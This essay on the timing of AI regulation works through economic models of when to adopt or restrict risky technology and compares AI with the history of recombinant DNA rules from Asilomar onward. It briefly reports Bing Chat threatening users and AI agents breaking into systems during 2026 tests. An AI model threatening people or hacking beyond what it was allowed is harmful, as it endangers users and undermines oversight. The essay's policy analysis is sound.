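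Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users, in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about what they put in writing. If an engineer emails a supervisor about a dangerous design, an injured customer's lawyer can show the email to a jury. Without a duty to document risks, a company may be legally safer if nobody writes them down.

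Some industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues call this a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that companies used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, helped the company deny the urgency of the risks from smoking. He later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

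Green's "always" is too strong. In the famous cases, the danger turned out to be real, and historians have had less reason to write about companies that asked for proof and were right. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that their article didn't disclose. Those ties are a good reason to read the article closely, but they don't refute it.

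Evidence can mislead regulators even if nobody hides anything. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on American AI policy, discusses "information capture", in which companies gain control over a decision by submitting large amounts of complex material. A regulator who asks for more evidence therefore gives an advantage to whoever can afford to supply the most. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts a similar argument that fishing fleets take too many fish because nobody knows exactly how many they can safely take, and political pressure pushes officials toward the more hopeful estimates.

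### Early rules stick too

Rules can also become locked in. Once a law is in force, companies hire compliance staff, auditors build businesses around it and officials spend careers enforcing it. They all lose something if a legislature replaces it, even with a better law. Acting early to prevent other kinds of lock-in can therefore make a mistaken rule hard to replace.

A permissive norm can persist in the same way. If companies have spent ten years building products without a licence, they see a licensing law as the loss of a right, and they have the revenue to fight it. Europe's strict law on gene editing and America's permissive Section 230, which protects websites from liability for their users' posts, have both been hard to change.

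*Architecture Without an Architect?* gives an example of a government restricting research too soon. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells, and the United States fell behind in the field. President Barack Obama lifted the limit in 2009. Supporters of the limit objected to destroying embryos and weren't trying to prevent accidents, so the case is better evidence of how long early restrictions last than of how well officials judge danger.

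Permissive AI norms currently seem more likely to last than restrictive ones, since governments have so far found AI rules easy to repeal or postpone. This should reassure people who fear that a bad early rule will last forever, but it also means that a good one may not last.

### Rules for uncertain times

Casper and colleagues would start with rules that produce information. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that ignorance about a risk can justify postponing a ban, but is a reason to require disclosure now.

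They list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully met nine. The United States, Britain and Canada had each met one, by setting up a government AI institute. Newsom's record suggests that such rules can win over people who want evidence first. A year after his veto, he signed California's frontier law, which relies mostly on process rules.

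Critics call process rules a slippery slope because the information developers disclose might lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. Their answer is good, but a bigger weakness is that disclosure alone doesn't stop a developer from filing an honest report about a dangerous model and then releasing it. Somebody also has to read the reports, and even the EU's enforcers are short of staff.

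Lawmakers can also write rules that officials can easily revise. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that if governments act under deep uncertainty, they must be able to tighten, loosen or redirect their controls as they learn. It proposes giving technical agencies more power to do this, but admits that this takes some decisions away from elected politicians. Kolt and colleagues prefer broad standards to detailed rules meant to anticipate everything. But rules that are easy to strengthen are usually also easy to weaken, and companies will lobby at every revision.

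The most cautious reply is to regulate early only where a mistake would be irreversible. For example, a government could require tests before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model, and leave most other uses of AI to general law until it knows more. This would spare most companies and limit the damage if the rule turned out to be wrong. Officials would still have to recognise irreversible harms in advance, and they would miss some.

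Even this narrow rule would slow some research if tests delayed the release of open models. Bengio and colleagues note that such models may allow more researchers to study how highly capable AI behaves. With a delay, independent researchers would have to wait longer to look for the dangers that regulators want to know about.

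## What do economic models say about when to regulate?

A delay gives people time to study a new technology, but it can also keep them from discovering its dangers through use. Economists have modelled this trade-off since the 1970s, first for wild land and pollution and more recently for AI. Their advice ranges from waiting decades to speeding up, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn and which mistakes people can undo.

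### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a country's hospitals could start using an AI system this year. They would gain $10 million a year if the system is safe and lose $20 million a year if it is harmful. Officials put the chance of harm at 30% and will learn whether the system is safe after one year, whether or not the hospitals use it. For simplicity, the example covers only two years.

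On average the system is worth $1 million a year (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20), so a simple cost-benefit analysis favours using it now. But if hospitals can't give it up once they have it, using it now is worth $2 million over the two years, while waiting a year and adopting it only if it is safe is worth $7 million (0.7 × 10). If hospitals can drop the system, using it now is better, with an average total of $8 million. They gain $1 million on average in the first year and $7 million in the second, because they keep the system only if it is safe.

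Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this argument about wild land, which people can build on later but can't restore once they have. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis stresses that the argument also requires people to have a chance to learn more. If they will know no more next year than they do today, waiting only loses them a year.

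*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates two amounts that economists call "option value." The first is the value of the information. In the hospital example, learning the truth raises the value of waiting from $1 million to $7 million, so the information is worth $6 million. The second is the net advantage of waiting, which is $5 million because waiting also costs the hospitals the $1 million they would have gained in the first year.

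Safety rules can be hard to undo too. If a government makes power stations install filters and the pollution turns out to be mild, nobody gets the money back. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, explains that unrecoverable costs are a reason to delay a rule, while irreparable damage is a reason to hurry. In his example, a $2 billion rule would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year, and each ton does $20 of damage a year while it stays in the environment. Under a conventional analysis, acting at once has a net benefit of $0.5 billion. But the government could wait ten years, find out whether the damage is really $10 or $30 a ton, and act only if it is $30.

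| Case | Saved by waiting | Lost by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the pollution disappears each year | $1.330 billion | $1.243 billion | Wait |
| 1% disappears each year | $1.330 billion | $1.492 billion | Act now |
| 2% disappears, and the damage will be $0 or $40 | $1.330 billion | $0.824 billion | Wait |

A small change in how long the pollution lasts is enough to reverse the answer. In the last row, greater uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting, even though the average damage is still $20. If the damage proves to be high, the government adopts the rule whether or not it waited. If the damage proves to be zero, a government that waited has avoided a useless expense. In this example, the case for early rules depends on damage that lasts. Uncertainty alone favors waiting, although people who want early rules often cite it as a reason to act.

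The economist Charles Sims writes in a seminar abstract that the irreversible costs of a policy often outweigh irreversible environmental damage in calculations of when to regulate. He counts political inflexibility among those costs, since a rule that nobody can repeal is riskier to adopt. This seems a weak reason to delay most of today's frontier AI rules, which are cheap to follow and easy to postpone, but a better reason to delay a licensing scheme that would force companies to redesign their products.

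### When time alone teaches

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) apply the same reasoning to AI. Each sector in their model starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have harmful uses in many sectors. Some sectors that already use it will then be unable to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that the chatbots harm students.

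Before a disaster, a sector can always adopt the technology a little later. So the question at each moment is whether the gain from using it now is worth the risk of being trapped with it now. A sector should use the new technology only if

αQN − QO > μλη [QO/(ρ − gO) − (α − δ)QN/(ρ − gN)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| QO | Quality of the old technology, equal to the sector's output with it | 1 |
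| QN | Quality of the new technology | 1.2 |
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| δ | Damage after a disaster, per unit of QN | 2 |
| ρ | Discount rate, by which people value the future less than the present | 5% a year |
| gO, gN | Growth rates of the old and new technologies | 1%; 3% or 4% a year |
| λ | Rate at which a disaster arrives, if there is going to be one | 10% a year |
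| η | Chance that a sector using the new technology can't switch back | 50% |
| μ | Probability that there is going to be a disaster | 20% at the start |

The left side of the rule is the extra output the sector gets from the new technology today. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and traps the sector, and the bracket is what a trapped sector loses. An income that starts at Q and grows at rate g forever is worth Q/(ρ − g) today. A trapped sector therefore gives up QO/(ρ − gO), the value of going back to the old technology. It is left with the new technology's output minus the damage, worth (α − δ)QN/(ρ − gN), which is negative here because the damage is greater than the output.

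If the new technology grows at 3%, the gain today is 0.2. A trapped sector loses 25 in old output and incurs 60 in net damage, for a total of 85. The rule becomes 0.2 > μ × 0.1 × 0.5 × 85, which simplifies to 0.2 > 4.25μ. The sector should therefore adopt once μ is below about 4.7%.

Waiting lowers μ, the probability that a disaster is coming, because a disaster that was coming would probably have struck after a while. Under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) for as long as no disaster occurs. The odds of a disaster therefore shrink by about 10% a year. They start at 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) and take about 16 years to reach 1 to 20 (close to 4.7%).

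| Growth of the new technology | Loss if trapped | Adopt once μ is below | Wait if the quality gap stays fixed | Wait if the gap widens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 85 | 4.7% | 16 years | 9 years |
| 4% | 145 | 2.8% | 22 years | 12 years |

Faster improvement can be a reason to wait longer before adopting a technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth makes the trap worse. In the example, an extra percentage point of growth doubles the net damage from 60 to 120. Faster growth also makes a short delay less harmful, because more of the benefits lie far in the future, and the sector still gets those if it adopts a few years late.

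The waits of 16 and 22 years are correct only if the new technology stays 20% better than the old one throughout. In reality, the gap would widen during the wait, which would increase the gain from switching and shorten both waits. The wait would still be longer for the faster-growing technology. But if the damage were smaller than the technology's output, faster growth could be a reason to adopt sooner.

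How soon a sector should adopt depends heavily on whether it can switch back. Suppose short contracts and backup systems cut the chance of being trapped from 50% to 10%. At 3% growth, the sector could then adopt as soon as μ was below 23.5%, so it wouldn't have to wait. In this case, following Collingridge's advice to keep technologies correctable would let the sector adopt up to 16 years earlier.

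Acemoglu and Lensman also ran the model with figures meant to be more realistic, in which sectors differ in how much damage they could suffer. On the best path, the least dangerous sectors adopt the new technology first, and adoption speeds up as confidence grows. Reaching every sector should take about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points. Their starting probability of 20% is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. No one knows the right probability, so these results only illustrate how slow the best path could be.

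Companies would adopt sooner because they bear only part of the damage. If a company in the example bore damage of 1 instead of 2, it would adopt once μ fell below 16%, which would take less than three years instead of 16 years. A tax on use could correct this if it equalled the expected damage to everyone else. When μ is 10%, the tax would be a quarter of the sector's output.

But the right tax differs by sector, and officials may not know enough to set dozens of them. Under a single tax for all sectors, the first companies to adopt the technology would be those that suffer least from the damage themselves, even if they do the most harm to others, such as social media platforms that profit from disinformation. Acemoglu and Lensman propose banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the rest alone. They prove that, in their model, some version of this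 policy is better than no regulation. The rule comes first and expires if no disaster occurs, which is the reverse of a capability-first strategy.

### When only use teaches

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about a technology's harms equally fast whether everyone uses it or nobody does. This is learning by waiting, or "lab learning" in Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). Gans asks what changes under learning by doing, where harms come to light only through use. The table shows the hospital example under both assumptions, in millions of dollars over two years.

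| | Time reveals the truth | Only use reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals can drop the system | Use now: 8; wait: 7 | Use now: 8; wait: 1 |
| Hospitals can't drop the system | Use now: 2; wait: 7 | Use now: 2; wait: 1 |

Waiting is clearly better only if people will learn whether the system is harmful without using it, and hospitals can't stop using it once they start. The case for early use is strongest when people learn from using the system and can stop. Officials should then accept up to a 50% chance of harm, compared with 33% if use taught them nothing. What they learn can justify early use even if the first year loses money on average.

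If hospitals can't drop the system once they adopt it, and only use reveals whether it is harmful, officials do best with a partial release. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of people who use the technology. With the hospital figures, officials would first let about 58% of hospitals use the system, which is worth about $3 million. If they couldn't learn from its use, they would let every hospital have it, so the prospect of learning makes them more cautious. It makes pessimistic officials more willing to allow the system. If the chance of harm were 35%, the system would lose money on average and officials who couldn't learn would refuse it, but officials who could learn would let about 46% of hospitals try it.

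People probably learn about AI's harms both from laboratory tests and from use after release, depending on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well where a product behaves in the field as it did in the test, as with medicines and building materials, but less well where the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm can look harmless at first and change users' behaviour only after wide release. No laboratory can reproduce that, so a government that waits for tests to settle the question may never get an answer.

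Learning about AI in the laboratory can carry some of the risks of using it, even though it is supposed to be safe. AI agents' break-ins during tests in 2026 showed this.

Gans also finds that a government that can repair harm well has less need to discover it early by putting AI into use. Spending on cyber defence or retraining workers therefore weakens the case for rushing AI into use to learn from it, at least where people can stop using the AI.

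### Testing on a few people first

A small trial would solve much of this problem if it taught people as much as a full release. If a trial in 1% of hospitals could reveal the truth, it would be worth almost $7 million even if those hospitals could never drop the system. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) bases its model on such trials, which it calls beta tests. In the model, a developer chooses how far its product departs from existing ones, and a larger departure makes the harm more uncertain. The developer can then release the product to everyone, or test it on a small group before deciding whether to do so.

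The developer and society both prefer an immediate release when uncertainty is low and a test first when it is high. At levels in between, the developer releases the product immediately even though a test would be better for society, because it considers the harm it suffers itself but ignores the harm to everyone else. For the same reason, it keeps some products on the market after bad test results when society would be better off without them.

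Testing can also justify bolder innovation. In one of Guerreiro and colleagues' numerical examples, a developer chooses an innovation level of 0.6. Officials acting for society would choose only 0.16 if they had to release the product to everyone at once, but 10.7 if they could test it first and withdraw it. This suggests a testing rule doesn't have to slow progress overall, even if it delays each release.

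Making developers pay for harm works badly when the harm could exceed what they can pay, though it seems simpler than testing. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in revenue has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but if the developer can't pay more than its revenue, its expected payment is only $10 million. A tax before release avoids this problem, but officials would have to know what the developer believes about the risk, and the developer could lie to lower its tax.

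Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour compulsory tests followed by official approval, as with medicines. This still leaves developers some room to take too much risk. Once a company has paid to build an overly ambitious product, a regulator who finds it acceptable in tests has no good reason to refuse it, and developers know this when they decide what to build.

Small trials are likely to miss rare harms. A test on 1,000 people, for example, has about a 99% chance of missing a harm that affects one person in 100,000. In an extension of the model, small tests often reveal nothing, and a developer may then do best to release the product either to nobody or to enough people to get a conclusive result.

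Companies may also keep what they learn to themselves. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) find that the policy that best protects society, whatever the company discovers, is a fixed fee at the start and a hard limit on how far the company can develop or deploy the technology. The company pays nothing extra to expand below the limit, so it stops early only because of bad news, not to save tax. It must stop at the limit even if its news is good.

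The hard limit protects against "weak optimism", in which each month without a disaster may make a company just confident enough to continue, although a regulator who knew the same facts would stop. With a tax that rises steadily with development and no hard limit, society's worst-case losses can grow without bound. Koh and Sanguanmoo would let the regulator move the limit, but only as its own beliefs change, so the regulator needs experts who can judge the evidence without relying on the company's confidence.

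### Technology speed limits

In a later paper, *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by waiting and learning by doing. They model a company that can expand a technology over time but can't shrink it again. The company learns from each expansion and from the passage of time, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's scale at each date and so limits how much it can grow between dates.

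A regulator might cap an AI agent service at one million users in January and expect to allow two million in July. It could allow four million instead if the first six months go well, or keep the cap at one million if they go badly. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it ran the company itself with only its own information. The company is always free to expand more slowly.

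Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that this speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result. The guarantee holds whatever the company learns, and for a range of companies that care less about harm than society does or gain more than society from success. No policy can guarantee a better result than the regulator would get by running the technology directly, because the company may know no more than the regulator. If the company knows more, it may go slower than the limit, perhaps to see whether bad news arrives. A company that cares less about harm than society does slows down only when society would gain at least as much from the delay as the company would, so its extra knowledge can't push the result below the guarantee.

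The second theorem concerns whether a regulator will stick to its policy. A company will ignore a regulator's threat to stop it if it expects the regulator to relent once the company has spent its money. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, their speed limit is the only policy that offers the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it. This is an advantage over a promise to regulate later, which a government often has reasons to break.

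The first theorem doesn't cover how well the policy performs on average. A regulator who knew a lot about how companies learn might do better with another rule. Speed limits also give people time to develop safeguards, a benefit that doesn't depend on learning. The theorems still hold when Koh and Sanguanmoo add this benefit to the model.

Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say how strict a limit on AI should be. In the June 2026 version of their paper, they called the 2023 open letter for a pause on giant AI experiments "premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. The agents' break-ins became widely known later that summer. An adaptive limit is meant to change in response to such news, which could justify a tighter limit without proving the earlier one wrong.

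### What the answers depend on

The recommended waits depend heavily on figures that no one can observe. In the Acemoglu–Lensman example with 3% growth, if a coming disaster would take 50 years on average to arrive instead of ten, the yearly risk is so small that the sector should adopt at once, even with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. Officials who agree that AI may be dangerous can still disagree about whether to wait if they expect the danger at different times.

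Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that everyone notices a disaster when it happens. But news of an incident can be slow to come out, as it was after the Medicare breach in Australia. If companies can keep incidents secret, officials who treat a lack of reports as evidence of safety will become confident too soon. Even people who favor waiting to regulate therefore have a reason to want incident reporting early.

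These models mostly leave out politics. In them, the regulator wants what is best for society and can tighten a limit whenever the evidence justifies it, however hard companies lobby. In the Acemoglu–Lensman model, the chance that a sector can't switch back is also fixed, although entrenchment probably raises it over time, which would strengthen the case for restraint at the start.

Gans models a single country, as do Guerreiro and colleagues, but rivals could strengthen or weaken the case for waiting to adopt AI. If a rival adopts AI first, a cautious country can learn from the rival's mistakes without taking the same risks, which makes waiting more attractive. Gans notes that the world may then learn too little, because each country prefers another to go first. But if the rival's AI can harm people abroad, the cautious country may suffer much of the damage anyway while giving up the benefits.

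In the speed-limit model, enforcement is perfect because a company that exceeds the cap faces an infinite penalty. Real enforcement is weaker, as South Korea's small fines and the EU's shortage of staff suggest. It also requires a regulator to measure how far a company has scaled its technology. If the penalty is small or nobody checks, companies will adopt the technology on their own timetable, which was less than three years instead of 16 in the Acemoglu–Lensman example.

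## What happened in biotechnology, where the rules came first?

In the 1970s biologists tried something close to the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. The biologists put strict limits on a new technique, recombinant DNA, before anyone had sold a product made with it, then loosened the limits as they learned more. In this technique, a researcher joins pieces of DNA from different organisms and puts the result into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies. The laws on genetically modified organisms that European governments adopted in 1990 have been much harder to loosen.

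### A pause and a meeting

Many laboratories worked with *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut and can pass genes to bacteria that cause disease. Some researchers feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal *Science*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria can copy. The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They had no power to stop anyone, but the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

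In February 1975, seven months after the letter, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and that standards should start strict and be revised as knowledge improved.

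| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes | Restricted access; safety cabinets for work that makes fine droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria |
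| High | Some work that could make a dangerous microbe more harmful | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste |
| Too dangerous for now | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes | Postpone the experiment |

Researchers could breed bacteria that hardly survived outside the laboratory, and a strain proven to be safer could qualify them for less strict physical containment requirements. The rule therefore gave the researchers it restricted a reason to invent safety measures.

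### Rules attached to grants

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the affected American research, issued its guidelines on June 23, 1976. *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* (NIH, 1976) explains that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They applied to NIH's own laboratories and to those of its grantees and contractors. Other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules for the research they funded. A university that broke the rules could lose its grants.

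The same guidelines were voluntary for companies that took no federal money. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, most of them to regulate the research, but none became law. Historians disagree about whether companies were made to follow the guidelines in the meantime. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that federal agencies compelled private laboratories to comply. But *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes industry's compliance as voluntary. So does *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*, a 1984 chapter by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which adds that the FDA would not make compliance a condition for approving products. These two accounts were written closer to the events and are more likely to be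 right.

The Office of Technology Assessment found no publicised case of a company breaking the guidelines, and reported that companies thought compliance was in their interest. The threat of legislation probably helped, because the likely alternative to voluntary compliance was many different local laws. Some cities and states had passed their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, held angry public hearings and set up a committee to review experiments.

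### How the guidelines loosened

Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, thought the guidelines needed revision within six months. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he regrets that the molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted more experts on infection. Those experts could have told them how unlikely it was that K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most laboratories, would become an epidemic germ.

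Yet the guidelines stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. Fredrickson had avoided formal procedures for changing them, partly to keep them flexible, but without an agreed procedure, critics could challenge how he made each change. NIH also had to write an environmental impact statement, which took until October 1977, and defend itself in two lawsuits. One lawsuit tried to block an experiment, designed by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, that would measure the danger. They wanted to put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and see whether the bacteria infected mice. A court let them go ahead, and they found the modified bacteria far less infectious than the virus.

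The revision that took effect in January 1979 finally included a procedure for changing the guidelines. Anyone could propose a change, NIH would publish the proposal at least 30 days before an open committee meeting, and the director would decide. The guidelines changed quickly after that.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Many experiments exempt; lower containment for others |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many K-12 experiments, often with notice only to a local committee |
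| November 1980 | Lower containment for other host organisms |
| July 1981 | K-12 and a few other hosts exempt |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

About 80% of studies used K-12, so exempting it freed most researchers. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed with Allan Campbell to make the guidelines voluntary and drop all penalties. The committee refused, but voted 17 to 3 for much simpler mandatory rules.

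NIH relied on a 1977 workshop where specialists reviewed what was known about K-12, on risk experiments such as Rowe and Martin's, and on years of ordinary laboratory work that produced no known harm. Biologists learned from both tests and laboratory use that most of the experiments were safe, without having to release modified bacteria widely.

### Did early rules hold the industry back?

The guidelines did slow some scientists. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its materials to a high-security military laboratory in England. Its competitor Genentech, founded in 1976, avoided the strictest rules by building the insulin genes from chemicals instead of copying human DNA, and it produced human insulin first. James Watson, who also signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the whole affair as a mistake.

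American biotechnology still grew quickly. By the end of 1981 investors had founded more than 80 companies to use the new methods. In 1982 American and British regulators approved human insulin made in bacteria, the first medicine produced with recombinant DNA. In 1983 private investment in American biotechnology passed $1 billion, and American companies led the world in the field. Cambridge, Massachusetts, became one of the industry's main centres despite its local rules.

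Japan is a better example of rules that might have held companies back. It limited which organisms researchers could use. It also required special government permission for work with more than 20 litres of culture, while the American guidelines left large-scale work to local safety committees. Companies had to work at that scale to develop any commercial product, and only six had obtained permission by the early 1980s.

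The Asilomar rules therefore seem to have delayed some research by a few years and done little harm to industry. The delay did patients little harm too, because diabetics could already use insulin from pigs and cattle. Delaying the first effective treatment for a fatal disease would have been much worse.

### Products in America, methods in Europe

Once companies wanted to sell modified crops, governments had to decide what to regulate. In 1986 the White House concluded that existing laws were mostly enough, and that agencies should judge a product by what it is and does rather than by how it was made. The FDA would regulate food and medicines, the Agriculture Department plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides and some microbes. Farmers started planting modified soybeans and maize widely in 1996, and these varieties now make up more than 90% of both crops in the United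 States.

Old laws fitted some of the new products badly. The FDA treated the added DNA in a fast-growing salmon as an animal drug and approved the fish in 2015, after its maker had waited about 20 years. The Agriculture Department regulated modified plants under laws on plant pests, so in 2016 it decided that it had no power over a gene-edited mushroom that contained no DNA from a pest. In practice, American oversight of crops also depended partly on how they were made.

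Europe's 1990 laws applied to any organism with genetic material altered in a way that doesn't occur naturally. They exempted older methods, including treating seeds with radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. A breeder could therefore mutate hundreds of genes this way without a special safety review, while a company that inserted one known gene needed approval.

The EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops in October 1998. Several governments said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing the crops. Many Europeans had lost faith in official assurances after British ministers insisted that beef was safe and then, in 1996, admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people. The EU passed the labelling and tracing rules in 2003 and approved a genetically modified maize for food in May 2004. No parliament had voted for the halt,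 and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that it had caused undue delay.

In 2012 scientists described CRISPR, a tool that can cut DNA at a chosen place and change or switch off a gene without leaving foreign DNA behind. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in July 2018 that plants made with such newer methods were subject to the full law on genetically modified organisms. The court read the law's exemption as covering only methods with a long safety record. That was a reasonable reading of the text, but it preserved a distinction legislators had drawn before CRISPR existed.

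*Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes the consequences. Companies often had to spend tens of millions of euros on studies to get approval under the old law, which favoured multinationals. About 92% of reported edits in plants switch off or slightly alter a gene, and standard tests generally can't distinguish these edits from natural mutations, so a rule based on the editing method would be hard to enforce. Meanwhile, the United States, Japan, Canada, China and the Philippines have approved about ten edited varieties for sale.

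The EU has now changed the law for plants. According to the European Commission, the new regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, and will apply from July 17, 2028, almost ten years after the court's ruling. The old rules apply until then. The Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* schedules the detailed rules for early 2028, and nobody can use the new procedures without them.

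The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out the regulation's two categories of edited plants.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic changes | Few, and of a kind conventional breeding could produce | More extensive or complex |
| Before sale | Officials check that the plant qualifies | Risk assessment and approval |
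| Labels | On seed bags | Full labelling and tracing |
| National bans on growing it | No special power | Allowed |
| Organic farming | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't enter Category 1. The reform still judges plants partly by how they were made, although Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, a reprint of a Parliament press release, describes it as a shift towards judging them by their final genetics. An edited Category 1 plant could have the same genes as a conventionally bred one, but only the edited plant would need a check and a special seed label, and organic farmers couldn't grow it. The old law also still covers edited animals, microbes and traditional genetically modified crops. GMWatch, a campaign group that opposes the reform, agrees in *Review 606* that industry has not managed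 to roll back the older restrictions.

This is strong evidence that an early norm, here treating small gene edits as uniquely risky, can outlast at least the safety reasons for it. In 2016 the US National Academies found no evidence that genetically modified crops on the market were more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. But they also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious farming problem. Many Europeans also object to patents or corporate control of seeds. Food safety studies don't address these concerns, so some of what looks like lock-in is policy that voters still want.

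Where the definition was written also affected how easy it was to change. NIH could revise its guidelines through a committee that met several times a year. In Europe, the definition was in legislation, so the Commission had to propose any change, and Parliament and national governments both had to agree to it. Supporters of organic farming and of food labelled free of modified ingredients had good reason to resist a change. England, no longer bound by EU law, passed its own act for edited plants and animals in 2023.

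### What Asilomar left out

Asilomar's organisers kept ethics and biological weapons off the agenda and concentrated on accidents. This probably helped them to agree in four days, but it left out some of the most serious dangers. In June 1982 the NIH committee considered banning the use of recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons and decided that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered this. The Soviet Union had joined the convention but was secretly using genetic engineering to develop more dangerous bacteria. An NIH guideline wouldn't have stopped the Soviet programme, and the convention had no inspectors.

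The public had little part in the meeting either. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the participants "an elite group of scientists, policymakers, and journalists". Fredrickson later did more to involve other people, through public hearings and published records. In December 1978 the government added 14 members to the NIH committee, including six who weren't biologists. Fredrickson had doubted that laypeople could follow the science, but came to think that they had calmed the politics. About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, and this time the organisers made biological weapons one of the main themes.

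A more basic objection is that the danger may never have been likely. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1984 that most experts thought the risks had been "drastically overstated". Containment might explain why there were no accidents in the first years, but researchers have since done far more experiments under much looser rules, and the National Library of Medicine knew of no new epidemic germ in three decades. We therefore can't learn from Asilomar whether early rules prevent disasters. It is better evidence that scientists can restrain themselves under uncertainty and that officials can loosen a rule once they know more.

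The test for late rules also applies to these early ones. NIH's guidelines bound publicly funded researchers and were enforceable because those who broke them could lose their grants. The guidelines probably prevented little harm, but they were also little burden after 1979. Europe's rules for edited plants were binding too, but they were expensive and hard to enforce, and they stayed in place long after scientists had better information. NIH's guidelines were the better choice, even though neither set of rules had much of a disaster to prevent.

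### How far AI resembles recombinant DNA

Like the biologists of 1974, AI developers have warned about their own work before anyone could measure the worst risks. Matching precautions to estimated danger also suits AI, and in 2023 Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on those of biology laboratories. But hacking by AI agents is already a demonstrated risk, so a rule on it would rely less on guesswork than the 1976 guidelines did.

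The differences between AI and biotechnology mostly make early restraint harder for AI. NIH paid for the research it regulated, whereas private investors pay for frontier models, so a government can't stop a developer by withdrawing a grant. It could attach conditions to public contracts, though a developer with enough other customers could refuse them. The leading biologists could also meet in one hall before their field had much of an industry, while AI companies already have enormous investments to protect.

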